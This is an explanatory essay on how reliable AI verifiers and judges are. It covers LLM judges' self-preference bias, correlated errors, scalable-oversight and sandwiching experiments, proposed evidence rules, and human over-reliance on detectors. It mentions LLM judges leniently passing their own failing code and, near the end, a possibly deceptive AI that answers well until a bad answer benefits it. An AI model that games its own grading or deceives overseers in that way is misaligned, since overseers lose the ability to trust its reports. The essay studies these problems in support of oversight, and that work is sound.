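A judge can still be biased when its own answers are excluded. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

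In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI judges favour answers from their own model family, using 9,312 judgements, none of which involved a judge's own output. They compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others can mistake good answers for bias. Measured that second way, Qwen looked biased by 16 points, largely because its answers were good. With the method they chose, a family received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for human ratings of quality did not shrink the effect, but adjusting for how predictable the judge found the text cut it by 61%. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the effect, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim to have shown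 causation.

Objective criteria do not always stop a model from favouring its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code would pass certain tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. The ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, so it must have wrongly passed very little of the other models' code. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically clear self-preference. Some models under-rated their own medical answers, and *UDA* (2025) also reports errors in both directions. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's bias on the task it will be used for.

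### A model that reviews its own kind of work

Software teams often ask the model that wrote a program to review it. One argument for this is that checking a program is a different task from writing it. A model that forgot a case while writing may notice it when asked to look for missing cases, just as people find errors in their own drafts. A second argument is that Chen and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are generally better judges, so a copy of the model that writes the best programs may be the best judge available.

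In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and rate its correctness. Ratings made in a new conversation separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99%. The AUC fell to 92% when the model rated the code in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Telling the model in a new conversation that the code was its own made little difference. The model's leniency toward its own code therefore seems to come from continuing the same conversation, which developers can easily avoid.

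The argument against using a fresh copy of a model to check its work is that a new conversation removes the earlier text but leaves the training unchanged. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a library function rejects negative numbers. It will write code that relies on this, and a fresh copy will approve the code because it learned the same error. Ding and colleagues report that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

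Asking the reviewer to reason for longer does not reliably make it more independent. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with their stricter control. In Kohli's panel, step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation between judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

How much a model's review of its own work should count probably depends on whether it objects or approves. If an objection comes with a failing input, the developer can test it regardless of who raised it. But if a fresh copy of the model finds nothing wrong, the developer learns only that two copies with the same training found no fault. Self-review in a new conversation takes little effort and can find faults, but a pass should not count as a second opinion.

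### Where independence comes from

The most dependable way to get independence is to use a different kind of evidence. A forged image that gets past a detector can still fail signature validation, whereas a second detector trained on the same images as the first adds much less independent evidence.

Physical records and experiments can also provide independent evidence, but someone still has to interpret them. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how the lab had identified them. The materials existed regardless of what the software predicted, but the claim of success also depended on the analysis of the measurements.

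Different training data should help too, but it is hard to arrange. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model or family for evaluation only, and warns that the bias may persist because models' training texts overlap. Users of commercial models usually cannot inspect those texts, but they can run both models on questions with known answers and count the shared mistakes.

People seem to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The human estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable. A person who reads the verifier's verdict before forming a view loses some independence.

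### When a weaker verifier is worth more

A more accurate verifier can be worth less than a weaker independent one if another check is already in place. Suppose a company's existing verifier misses 100 of 1,000 faults, and the company can add one of two others:

- Verifier A misses only 50 of the 1,000 faults, but all 50 are among the 100 that the existing verifier misses.
- Verifier B misses 300 of the 1,000, independently of the existing verifier, so it misses about 30 of those 100.

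Adding A leaves 50 faults undetected and adding B leaves about 30, even though A alone misses one-sixth as many as B alone. To choose between them, the company needs to know how each performs on the faults the existing verifier misses, which it cannot learn from overall accuracy. If it could also replace the existing verifier, the best choice would be to use A and B together, which would leave only about 15 faults undetected if their misses are also independent.

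False alarms could reverse the choice. Suppose there are also 9,000 good items, of which A wrongly flags 1% and B 10%. B then catches 20 more faults than A but raises 810 more false alarms, about 40 for each extra fault. That may be worthwhile when checking aircraft software but not when checking spelling.

Kohli's panel showed a similar effect on a small scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower error rate than Llama 4 Scout (32.4% against 33.2%), yet removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while removing Scout lowered it. Gemini's errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, whereas Scout added more independence than any other judge.

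Differences are also useful when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. This is better evidence that differences help than that weak teachers do, because the small models had already been trained on the tasks and started about 4 percentage points ahead.

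In practice, a verifier's accuracy often matters more than its independence, because the available models are too similar. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using a simple classifier to read each model's internal activity, instead of taking its yes-or-no answer, reduced the share more, from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of that improvement came from more accurate verdicts, and the errors were no less correlated. A company that can choose only among similar language models may therefore do best to pick the most accurate one and look for independence in a test run, a signed record or a person who has not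 seen the verdict.

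## Testing a verifier when the right answers are unknown

A company needs test items with known answers to choose the most accurate verifier. But people delegate verification because they can't judge the outputs themselves, so they usually can't tell whether the verifier was right either. A second verifier could supply the answers, but then somebody has to test that verifier too. Commercial detectors, for example, supplied the answers for some of the recordings that Chandra and colleagues used to score those detectors.

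*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this problem for scalable oversight. It also raises the question of what overseers should do when a system trained this way seems to be misbehaving but may instead be right about something they do not understand.

### Thermometers and gravitational waves

Scientists had the same problem before they had a thermometer they could trust. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by Hasok Chang, describes how instrument makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them evenly. Thermometers filled with different liquids then agreed at both ends but not in the middle. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, scientists needed to know the true temperature, but they couldn't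 measure that without a thermometer they already trusted.

In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating how warm the mixture should be. Mercury thermometers gave the readings closest to his calculations. However, he had assumed that water always takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree, and nobody could check that without a thermometer already known to be accurate.

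In the 1840s, Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. His test could rule out a type of thermometer, because two thermometers that give different readings in the same bath cannot both be right, but it could not show that the air thermometers were right.

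Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*. People start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People first trusted early thermometers because the readings generally agreed with their sense of touch, and later used thermometers to show that touch can mislead. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to a hand that has just been in cold water.

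AI developers can improve verifiers in stages, as scientists did with thermometers. Human ratings helped train CriticGPT, which then found errors that human raters had missed. Developers could correct those ratings and use them to train a better critic. But confidence in thermometers grew partly because instruments based on different physical effects came to agree, whereas language models trained on much the same text may agree because they share a mistake.

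The sociologist Harry Collins drew a more sceptical conclusion from the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting far more of them than theory allowed, and most of the physicists who built similar detectors found nothing. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins points out that whether these were good detectors depended on whether there were waves to detect, and that physicists needed a good detector to find that out. He calls this the *experimenters' regress*. The regress does not arise for a powerful laser, because anyone can see whether it burns through the target. Without such a sign, Collins argues, evidence and logic alone cannot settle the dispute, and scientists also rely on things like one another's reputations.

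The philosopher of science Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that Weber's critics had good reasons for rejecting his results. They had fed artificial pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their method picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals at two laboratories whose recordings turned out to be about four hours apart. Collins answers that the pulses are a fair test only if they resemble the unknown signal, and whether they did was part of the dispute. The timing error seems harder to answer, because a method that finds simultaneous signals in recordings made hours apart is faulty whatever gravitational waves look like.

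Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras argued in 2002 that the regress is a version of an ancient sceptical puzzle, and that scientists escape it by arguing until one side has no good reply left. That seems a fair description of what happened to Weber's claim, but it is less reassuring when hardly anyone outside the company can examine the verifier.

### Where the right answers can come from

People can test a verifier by planting faults in the items it checks. Gravitational-wave researchers tested themselves in the same way. In September 2010, a few of them secretly added a false signal to the data, and their colleagues had drafted a paper about it before learning six months later that it was planted.

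Suppose a tester hides 50 bugs in a program, and a code critic finds 40 of them plus 24 real bugs that nobody knew about. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the critic catches 80% of both, so the program had about 30 real bugs and 6 remain. If the critic catches only 40% of real bugs, there were 60 and 36 remain. The test result is the same in both cases, so the tester needs another reason to think the planted bugs resemble real ones. CriticGPT's lead over human reviewers was much larger on planted bugs than on naturally occurring ones, which suggests that the two kinds often differ.

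*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of correct and flawed solutions in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming. Some flaws are mistakes that language models made on questions chosen for their difficulty. Models inserted others on request, and people then reviewed them. Experts wrote the flawed solutions for a set of very hard science questions. The right answer was not always clear even to experts, who marked only 222 of 319 medical items as unambiguous and ready to use.

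Sometimes the right answer becomes known later. *TastyBench* ranks research papers by how fast they gather citations, to test whether a model would have predicted the ranking. This assumes that the later outcome measures what people cared about, but citations also reward fashionable topics. Outcomes may also be known only for the outputs a verifier accepts. If it rejects a research proposal and nobody carries the proposal out, nobody learns whether it would have worked, so wrong rejections stay hidden.

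Testers can also try the verifier on items that are easy enough for people to judge, and extrapolate to harder ones. This can work. Gao and colleagues derived a formula from up to 1,000 answers, and it held for 60,000. But extrapolation assumes that the verifier will keep working in the same way. A critic that checks school mathematics by solving each problem may start to rely on how confident the solution sounds when it can no longer solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues raise a similar worry that in debate, telling the truth may become less of an advantage as questions get harder.

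Consistency tests are the closest to Regnault's method, and they need no right answers. If a judge prefers answer A when it comes first and answer B when the order is reversed, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, provided one answer is better. A judge that does this on 30% of pairs is therefore wrong at least 15% of the time, averaged over both orders. But a judge that always picks the longer answer passes the test perfectly, so consistency is good evidence only against errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

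### Tasks that experts can do and judges cannot

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight on tasks where a model knows more than the people supervising it but less than experts. This is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between the two groups'. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result only at the end. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can eventually use it on tasks where they have no experts to ask.

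Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants couldn't read in the five minutes they had for each question. Answer keys took the place of experts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

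| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, although only four participants' results counted on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each group, who had scored far above the others without help and so did not fit the role of a non-expert. Excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

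The participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising a model on a truly unfamiliar task could not do this. The participants were also overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their method was not good enough for high-stakes use, and they presented the experiment mainly as evidence that researchers can study the problem with existing models.

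### A good score without any checking

The participants described sensible ways of checking the model, such as asking about each option separately or for a quotation from the story. *Confirmation bias*, whose lead author is also Gabriel Recchia, reanalysed the transcripts to see whether such questioning explained the results. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

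The reanalysis suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If *k* is the share of questions a person knows and *m* is the model's accuracy on the others, this strategy gives

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

On questions with four options, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as people did alone. If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and it is right 57% of the time, they will score about 76%. Participants with the model scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. Still, people could have reached about this score without catching any of the model's errors on the questions they did not know.

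The transcripts do not prove that this happened, because harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The strategy also can't explain the result on the stories, where the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. Few participants could have known those answers in five minutes, but they could ask for a quotation and search for it in the text. The story results are therefore better evidence that people were checking the model's answers.

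The difference matters as models improve. Suppose people answer the questions they can and accept the model's answers to the rest. If they know none of the answers, *k* is zero and they are exactly as accurate as the model, so they provide no oversight. A method of oversight should therefore have to beat both this strategy and accepting every answer the model gives. Otherwise, a good score may show only that the model is good.

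Many experiments use a much easier baseline. In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge who always defers scores 50%. This gives researchers plenty of wrong advice to study, but people often use models that are right most of the time, and deference is then hard to beat. *Confirmation bias* found no overall advantage for either of two simple methods it tested. If a model were right 90% of the time, a judge with the 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues found after debates would do worse than someone who accepted every answer, although judges might also be more accurate with such a model.

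Deferring to the model is a baseline for comparison, not a recommendation. A judge who rejects several good answers but stops one dangerous one may be worth having, even if deferring would be more accurate overall. To tell whether a judge does this, researchers need to report results separately for the cases where the model was wrong.

Testers can also check whether a verifier found the actual fault. *FindTheFlaws* scores a verifier separately on recognising that a solution is flawed and on identifying the error an expert found. It includes arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misdescribe what is wrong with it. A language model checks whether the verifier's description of the error matches the expert's, so the test itself depends on a verifier. But comparing two descriptions of an error is much easier than finding the error, and people can check a sample of the comparisons.

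### Benchmarks and the people who label them

*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the best of four answers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most of the questions came from real chatbot users. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower than on the first version of the benchmark. Their scores predicted well whether they would help with best-of-n sampling, but were less reliable for reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it and the policy came from different base models. So even a test with correct labels may not predict how well a verifier will work in use.

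On some tasks, even the labels are a matter of opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and every other model fell within that range.

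Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. When a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only these strongly confident ratings, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

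This filtering made the labels more reliable by removing the closest cases, which may be where good judgement matters most. Some of the original disagreements came from plain mistakes, such as the 17% in which one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 21%, the researchers weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently, and neither was obviously wrong.

The estimate for people came from comparing the labels with ratings by researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. Suppose that each pair has a better proposal and that both sides are equally accurate and make independent errors. If *a* is their accuracy, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

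a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This gives an accuracy of about 87%, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. By the same calculation, Fable 5 would be right about 64% of the time. These assumptions are too simple, but they show why a score of 77% does not mean the researchers were wrong about 23% of the pairs.

Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this test covered only 18 pairs. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models could give a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models had no web search.

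The models' low scores may mean that progress in mathematics and programming has not brought equally good judgement about research. The labels record what ten people preferred after a short look, so a strong model could also score badly by noticing things they missed. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is Collins's regress again. Carrying out some of the proposals on which the model and the researchers disagree would provide independent evidence, but would be slow and expensive.

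### What courts ask for

American courts regularly decide whether to admit results that neither the judge nor the jury can check. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party presenting an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider factors such as testing, peer review, and a method's known or potential error rate, but it did not set a maximum acceptable rate.

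Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not apply when there is no expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring AI output offered without an expert to meet the same standards as expert testimony. The latest draft, in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error."

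Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the tests took place in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. But the party offering it could still get it admitted by having an expert explain the system's training and by presenting studies that show a low error rate. As in Durán and Formanek's account of simulations, a good record can partly make up for opacity. The note does not define a low error rate or include a method for testers to establish the right answers.

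Proposed Rule 707 has not taken effect and may never do so. The advisory committee published the first version in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026, it revised the rule but decided to consult technical experts before going further. The revised version would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the earliest it could take effect was more than three years away. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials have been moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

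The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes treating statements by AI as hearsay. The hearsay rule usually prevents witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. Furman reports the committee's view that the rule is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin replies in effect that the rule's many exceptions already offer a way to sort reliable statements from unreliable ones. They may, but judges applying those exceptions to a detector would still need to know how often it is wrong.

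The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve. A party who calls a recording fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely authentic than not. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee discussed deepfakes with a panel of experts in October. One of the experts, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not expect that any scientific method would detect AI images in the future.

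So far, the committee has seen little need for the rule. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 respondents said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. But Brinsa points out that the survey could not include fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case, a federal grand jury indicted someone based on fabricated audiovisual material from an informant, though nobody has established that AI produced it. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

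## How people rely on verifiers that are sometimes wrong

When a judge admits a detector's result as evidence, the jurors still decide how much to believe it. Even a well-tested detector will sometimes be wrong, and the harm from an error depends on what people do with the result. Reliance on a verifier is *appropriate* when people accept its correct results and reject its wrong ones.

### Why an average is not enough

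Suppose two editors each check 100 clips with a detector that is right about 80 of them, and each follows its verdict on 80 clips. The first follows all 80 correct verdicts and rejects the 20 wrong ones, so she is right about all 100. The second follows the 20 wrong verdicts and 60 of the correct ones, so he is right about only 60. Counting how often they agreed with the detector would show no difference between them.

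Asking them how much they trust it would not help much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Their answers therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice, and neither measure shows whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people sometimes have to use a tool they distrust.

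Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a two-part measure. The person first answers alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the measure and the four possible outcomes when the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right.

| First answer | Advice | Person changes the answer | Person keeps the answer |
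|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives one ratio:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Suppose an editor is wrong at first on 30 clips where the detector is right, and she switches to the detector's answer on 24 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 0.8. On another 10 clips, she is right at first and the detector is wrong. She keeps her answer on 4 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. Following the detector corrected 24 of her mistakes and caused 6 new ones.

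The measure does not cover cases where the first answer and the advice agree. If an editor and her detector both classify a fake clip as genuine, nobody can tell from her final answer whether the detector influenced her. The procedure may also change what it measures, because people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see the detector's score first. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for an answer before showing the advice, but a newsroom may well run the detector before anyone has formed a view.

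### Three reasons for accepting a wrong verdict

Suppose a detector labels a fake clip "genuine" and an editor believes it. She may have noticed a hand with six fingers and dismissed it because the software found nothing wrong. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

She may instead have looked for more information but given more weight to whatever supported the label. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. It can happen without a machine, since a colleague's opinion could have given her the same belief. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites a related finding that people who agree with an AI system's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely.

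The third possibility is that she did nothing wrong. If she saw nothing odd in the clip, and knew that the detector is right on 90% of such clips while she is right on 60%, following it was her best choice. This is rational deference, and it will sometimes lead to a false accept.

All three count as over-reliance if she would have judged the clip correctly without the detector, so researchers need more than the final answer to tell them apart. They can vary the tool's accuracy, since a person who defers for good reasons should defer less to a less accurate tool. They can also make contrary evidence easy to see, or record how people's confidence changes as they learn more.

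### Advice about fakes

Early experiments with deepfake detectors mostly found that people ignored good advice. *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues in which people who saw a model's prediction adjusted their answer only 24% of the time and changed their verdict only 12% of the time. It also cites an experiment in which people advised by a model that was 90% accurate were right only 63% of the time, so they must have rejected a lot of correct advice.

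In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to a detector's stated error rate. They recruited 400 people, 390 of whom gave usable answers, and showed them pictures of faces with verdicts from two supposed detectors. They described one as having a 30% false positive rate and the other 3%. Neither detector existed, and half of each one's verdicts were wrong.

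Participants who had not read about the dangers of deepfakes gave the same answer as the supposedly better detector after 59% of its "synthetic" verdicts, compared with 53% for the worse one. After "real" verdicts, they gave the same answer 67% of the time for the better detector and 74% for the worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expected a detector that often flags real faces to miss few fakes. That would be sensible if the two detectors differed only in their threshold for flagging a face. But if they missed equally many fakes, a "real" verdict from the better detector would be stronger evidence that the face was real.

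The researchers also misdescribed the error rate. They told participants that a 30% rate means that 30 of every 100 images flagged as fake are real, but it means that the detector flags 30 of every 100 real images as fake. The participants may therefore have responded reasonably to a different number from the one the researchers meant.

Across all conditions, participants agreed with about 71% of "real" verdicts and 58% of "synthetic" ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are readier to believe a "real" label. A simpler explanation could be that participants were generally inclined to call faces real, as the students in the Florida study were. They called about 71% of faces real when these were labelled "real" and 42% when they were labelled "synthetic". The labels therefore moved their answers by about 29 percentage points, although they were no more accurate than coin tosses.

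Participants' stated trust in the detectors did not predict whether they followed them. Average trust was below the middle of the scale for both, at 3.75 out of 7 for the better detector and 3.62 for the worse. So a tool can influence people a good deal even when they say they do not trust it.

People also respond to who gives the advice, even when its quality barely differs. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate how much of each of 30 news articles a person had written, with the rest coming from the early language model GPT-2. After a first estimate, the students saw one from GPT-4 or from another student, then gave a second. The researchers measured how far the advice moved them:

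weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and moves to 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The students gave more weight to ChatGPT's advice than to their peers', although the two were almost equally accurate. ChatGPT's estimates were off by 27.9 percentage points on average and the peers' by 28.1, while always answering 50 would have been off by about 40. In the main experiment, students also relied more on ChatGPT than a separate group relied on linguistics experts, but this reversed in a later round. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI detection had changed in the meantime. A tool's reputation can evidently change how much people rely on it even when its accuracy stays the same.

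People's reliance on a tool also depends on their experience with it. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), AI advice improved people's detection of deepfakes. A computational model of their choices indicated that their willingness to agree with the AI depended on changing trust, which was shaped by how good they expected the AI to be. Changing trust is helpful if people learn from the tool's actual mistakes. But someone who wrongly believes that a fake is genuine will count a correct "fake" verdict against the detector, so their trust can fall even when the detector is right.

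### Twenty minutes of research

People might correct more of a tool's mistakes when they can investigate an answer for themselves. The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they searched online for about 20 minutes per question, without AI, and gave a last estimate.

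Half of the participants also received research guidance from the same model, GPT-4, in the form of six questions to look into. The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer, since GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Experts later examined the guidance for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

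More troublingly, research made participants surer of GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," after finding nothing that disputed it. Finding nothing supports an answer only to the extent that the search would have exposed a wrong one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A participant who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right should become 83% confident after finding no contradiction and drop to 27% after finding one. Confidence should rise for the 60% of wrong answers where the search finds no contradiction. But average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 60%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

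The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, and the participant's remark fits that explanation. However, everyone saw the model's answer before searching. People who searched without seeing it might have made the same mistakes, if the pages a layperson finds about surgery or hearsay are misleading on those twelve questions. So the experiment shows that independent research can fail as a check, but not how much of the failure came from seeing the answer first. The searches still had some value, because participants' confidence moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

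### Radiologists

The freelancers could hardly judge surgical questions, but radiologists are trained to read the images they are shown, so they should be better at noticing a tool's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that an AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

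| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would have found the three groups equally good. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

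After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists had some reason to expect the next one to be right, and an inexperienced radiologist might reasonably have deferred to it. The experts had less excuse because they could see the evidence and had years of practice in interpreting it, so their errors look more like automation bias. The result also suggests that requiring a qualified person to approve each verdict is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

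### When following a better judge is not a bias

If a tool is right more often than its user, the user will usually do better by following it, even though that means accepting some of the tool's mistakes. People who study over-reliance can therefore seem to blame users for sensible behaviour.

Suppose a person judges 60 of 100 clips correctly and a detector judges 85 correctly, with independent errors. They will disagree on 43 clips, and the detector will be right on 34 of those. If the person always follows the detector, they correct 34 mistakes and make 9 new ones. Their relative AI reliance is a perfect 1 and their relative self-reliance is 0, the worst possible score, although they could not do better without some way to tell which 9 of the 43 the detector got wrong. A low self-reliance score therefore does not prove that someone is biased.

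But people often do have some way to tell when a verifier is wrong. A viewer who sees a drumstick vanish knows something about that clip that the detector's average accuracy does not reflect. Ignoring such a clue is a mistake even if the detector is better overall. The objection therefore applies only to people who have no evidence of their own available, as may have been the case for the freelancers with Lojban.

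The objection also assumes that the user has good reason to think the tool is better. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when that reason is missing. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. Some had a helpful model that always argued for the right answer, and others had an unhelpful one that always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback after each conversation, participants went along with the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time.

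These people were not necessarily careless. The questions were so misleading that students in an earlier test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants who disagreed with the model could infer very little about who was wrong. They seem to have relied on a general expectation that such models know a lot. In the experiments with feedback, reliance started high and fell when the model proved wrong, instead of building up as it proved right. That expectation may be accurate for AI models on average, but it doesn't keep people from relying on a bad one.

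When participants received feedback, their trust was warranted in the sense that it depended on the model's accuracy. Participants without feedback followed the bad model at least as readily as the good one, like the editor who trusts a detector because it displays a percentage.

A good record can also mislead people. After the model had been right in four conversations, it could talk participants out of a correct answer in the fifth. Deferring to it was reasonable, but made them vulnerable to a producer that gives good answers until it benefits from giving a bad one. Someone supervising an AI system that may be deceptive can't assume from its past accuracy that its next answer will be right.

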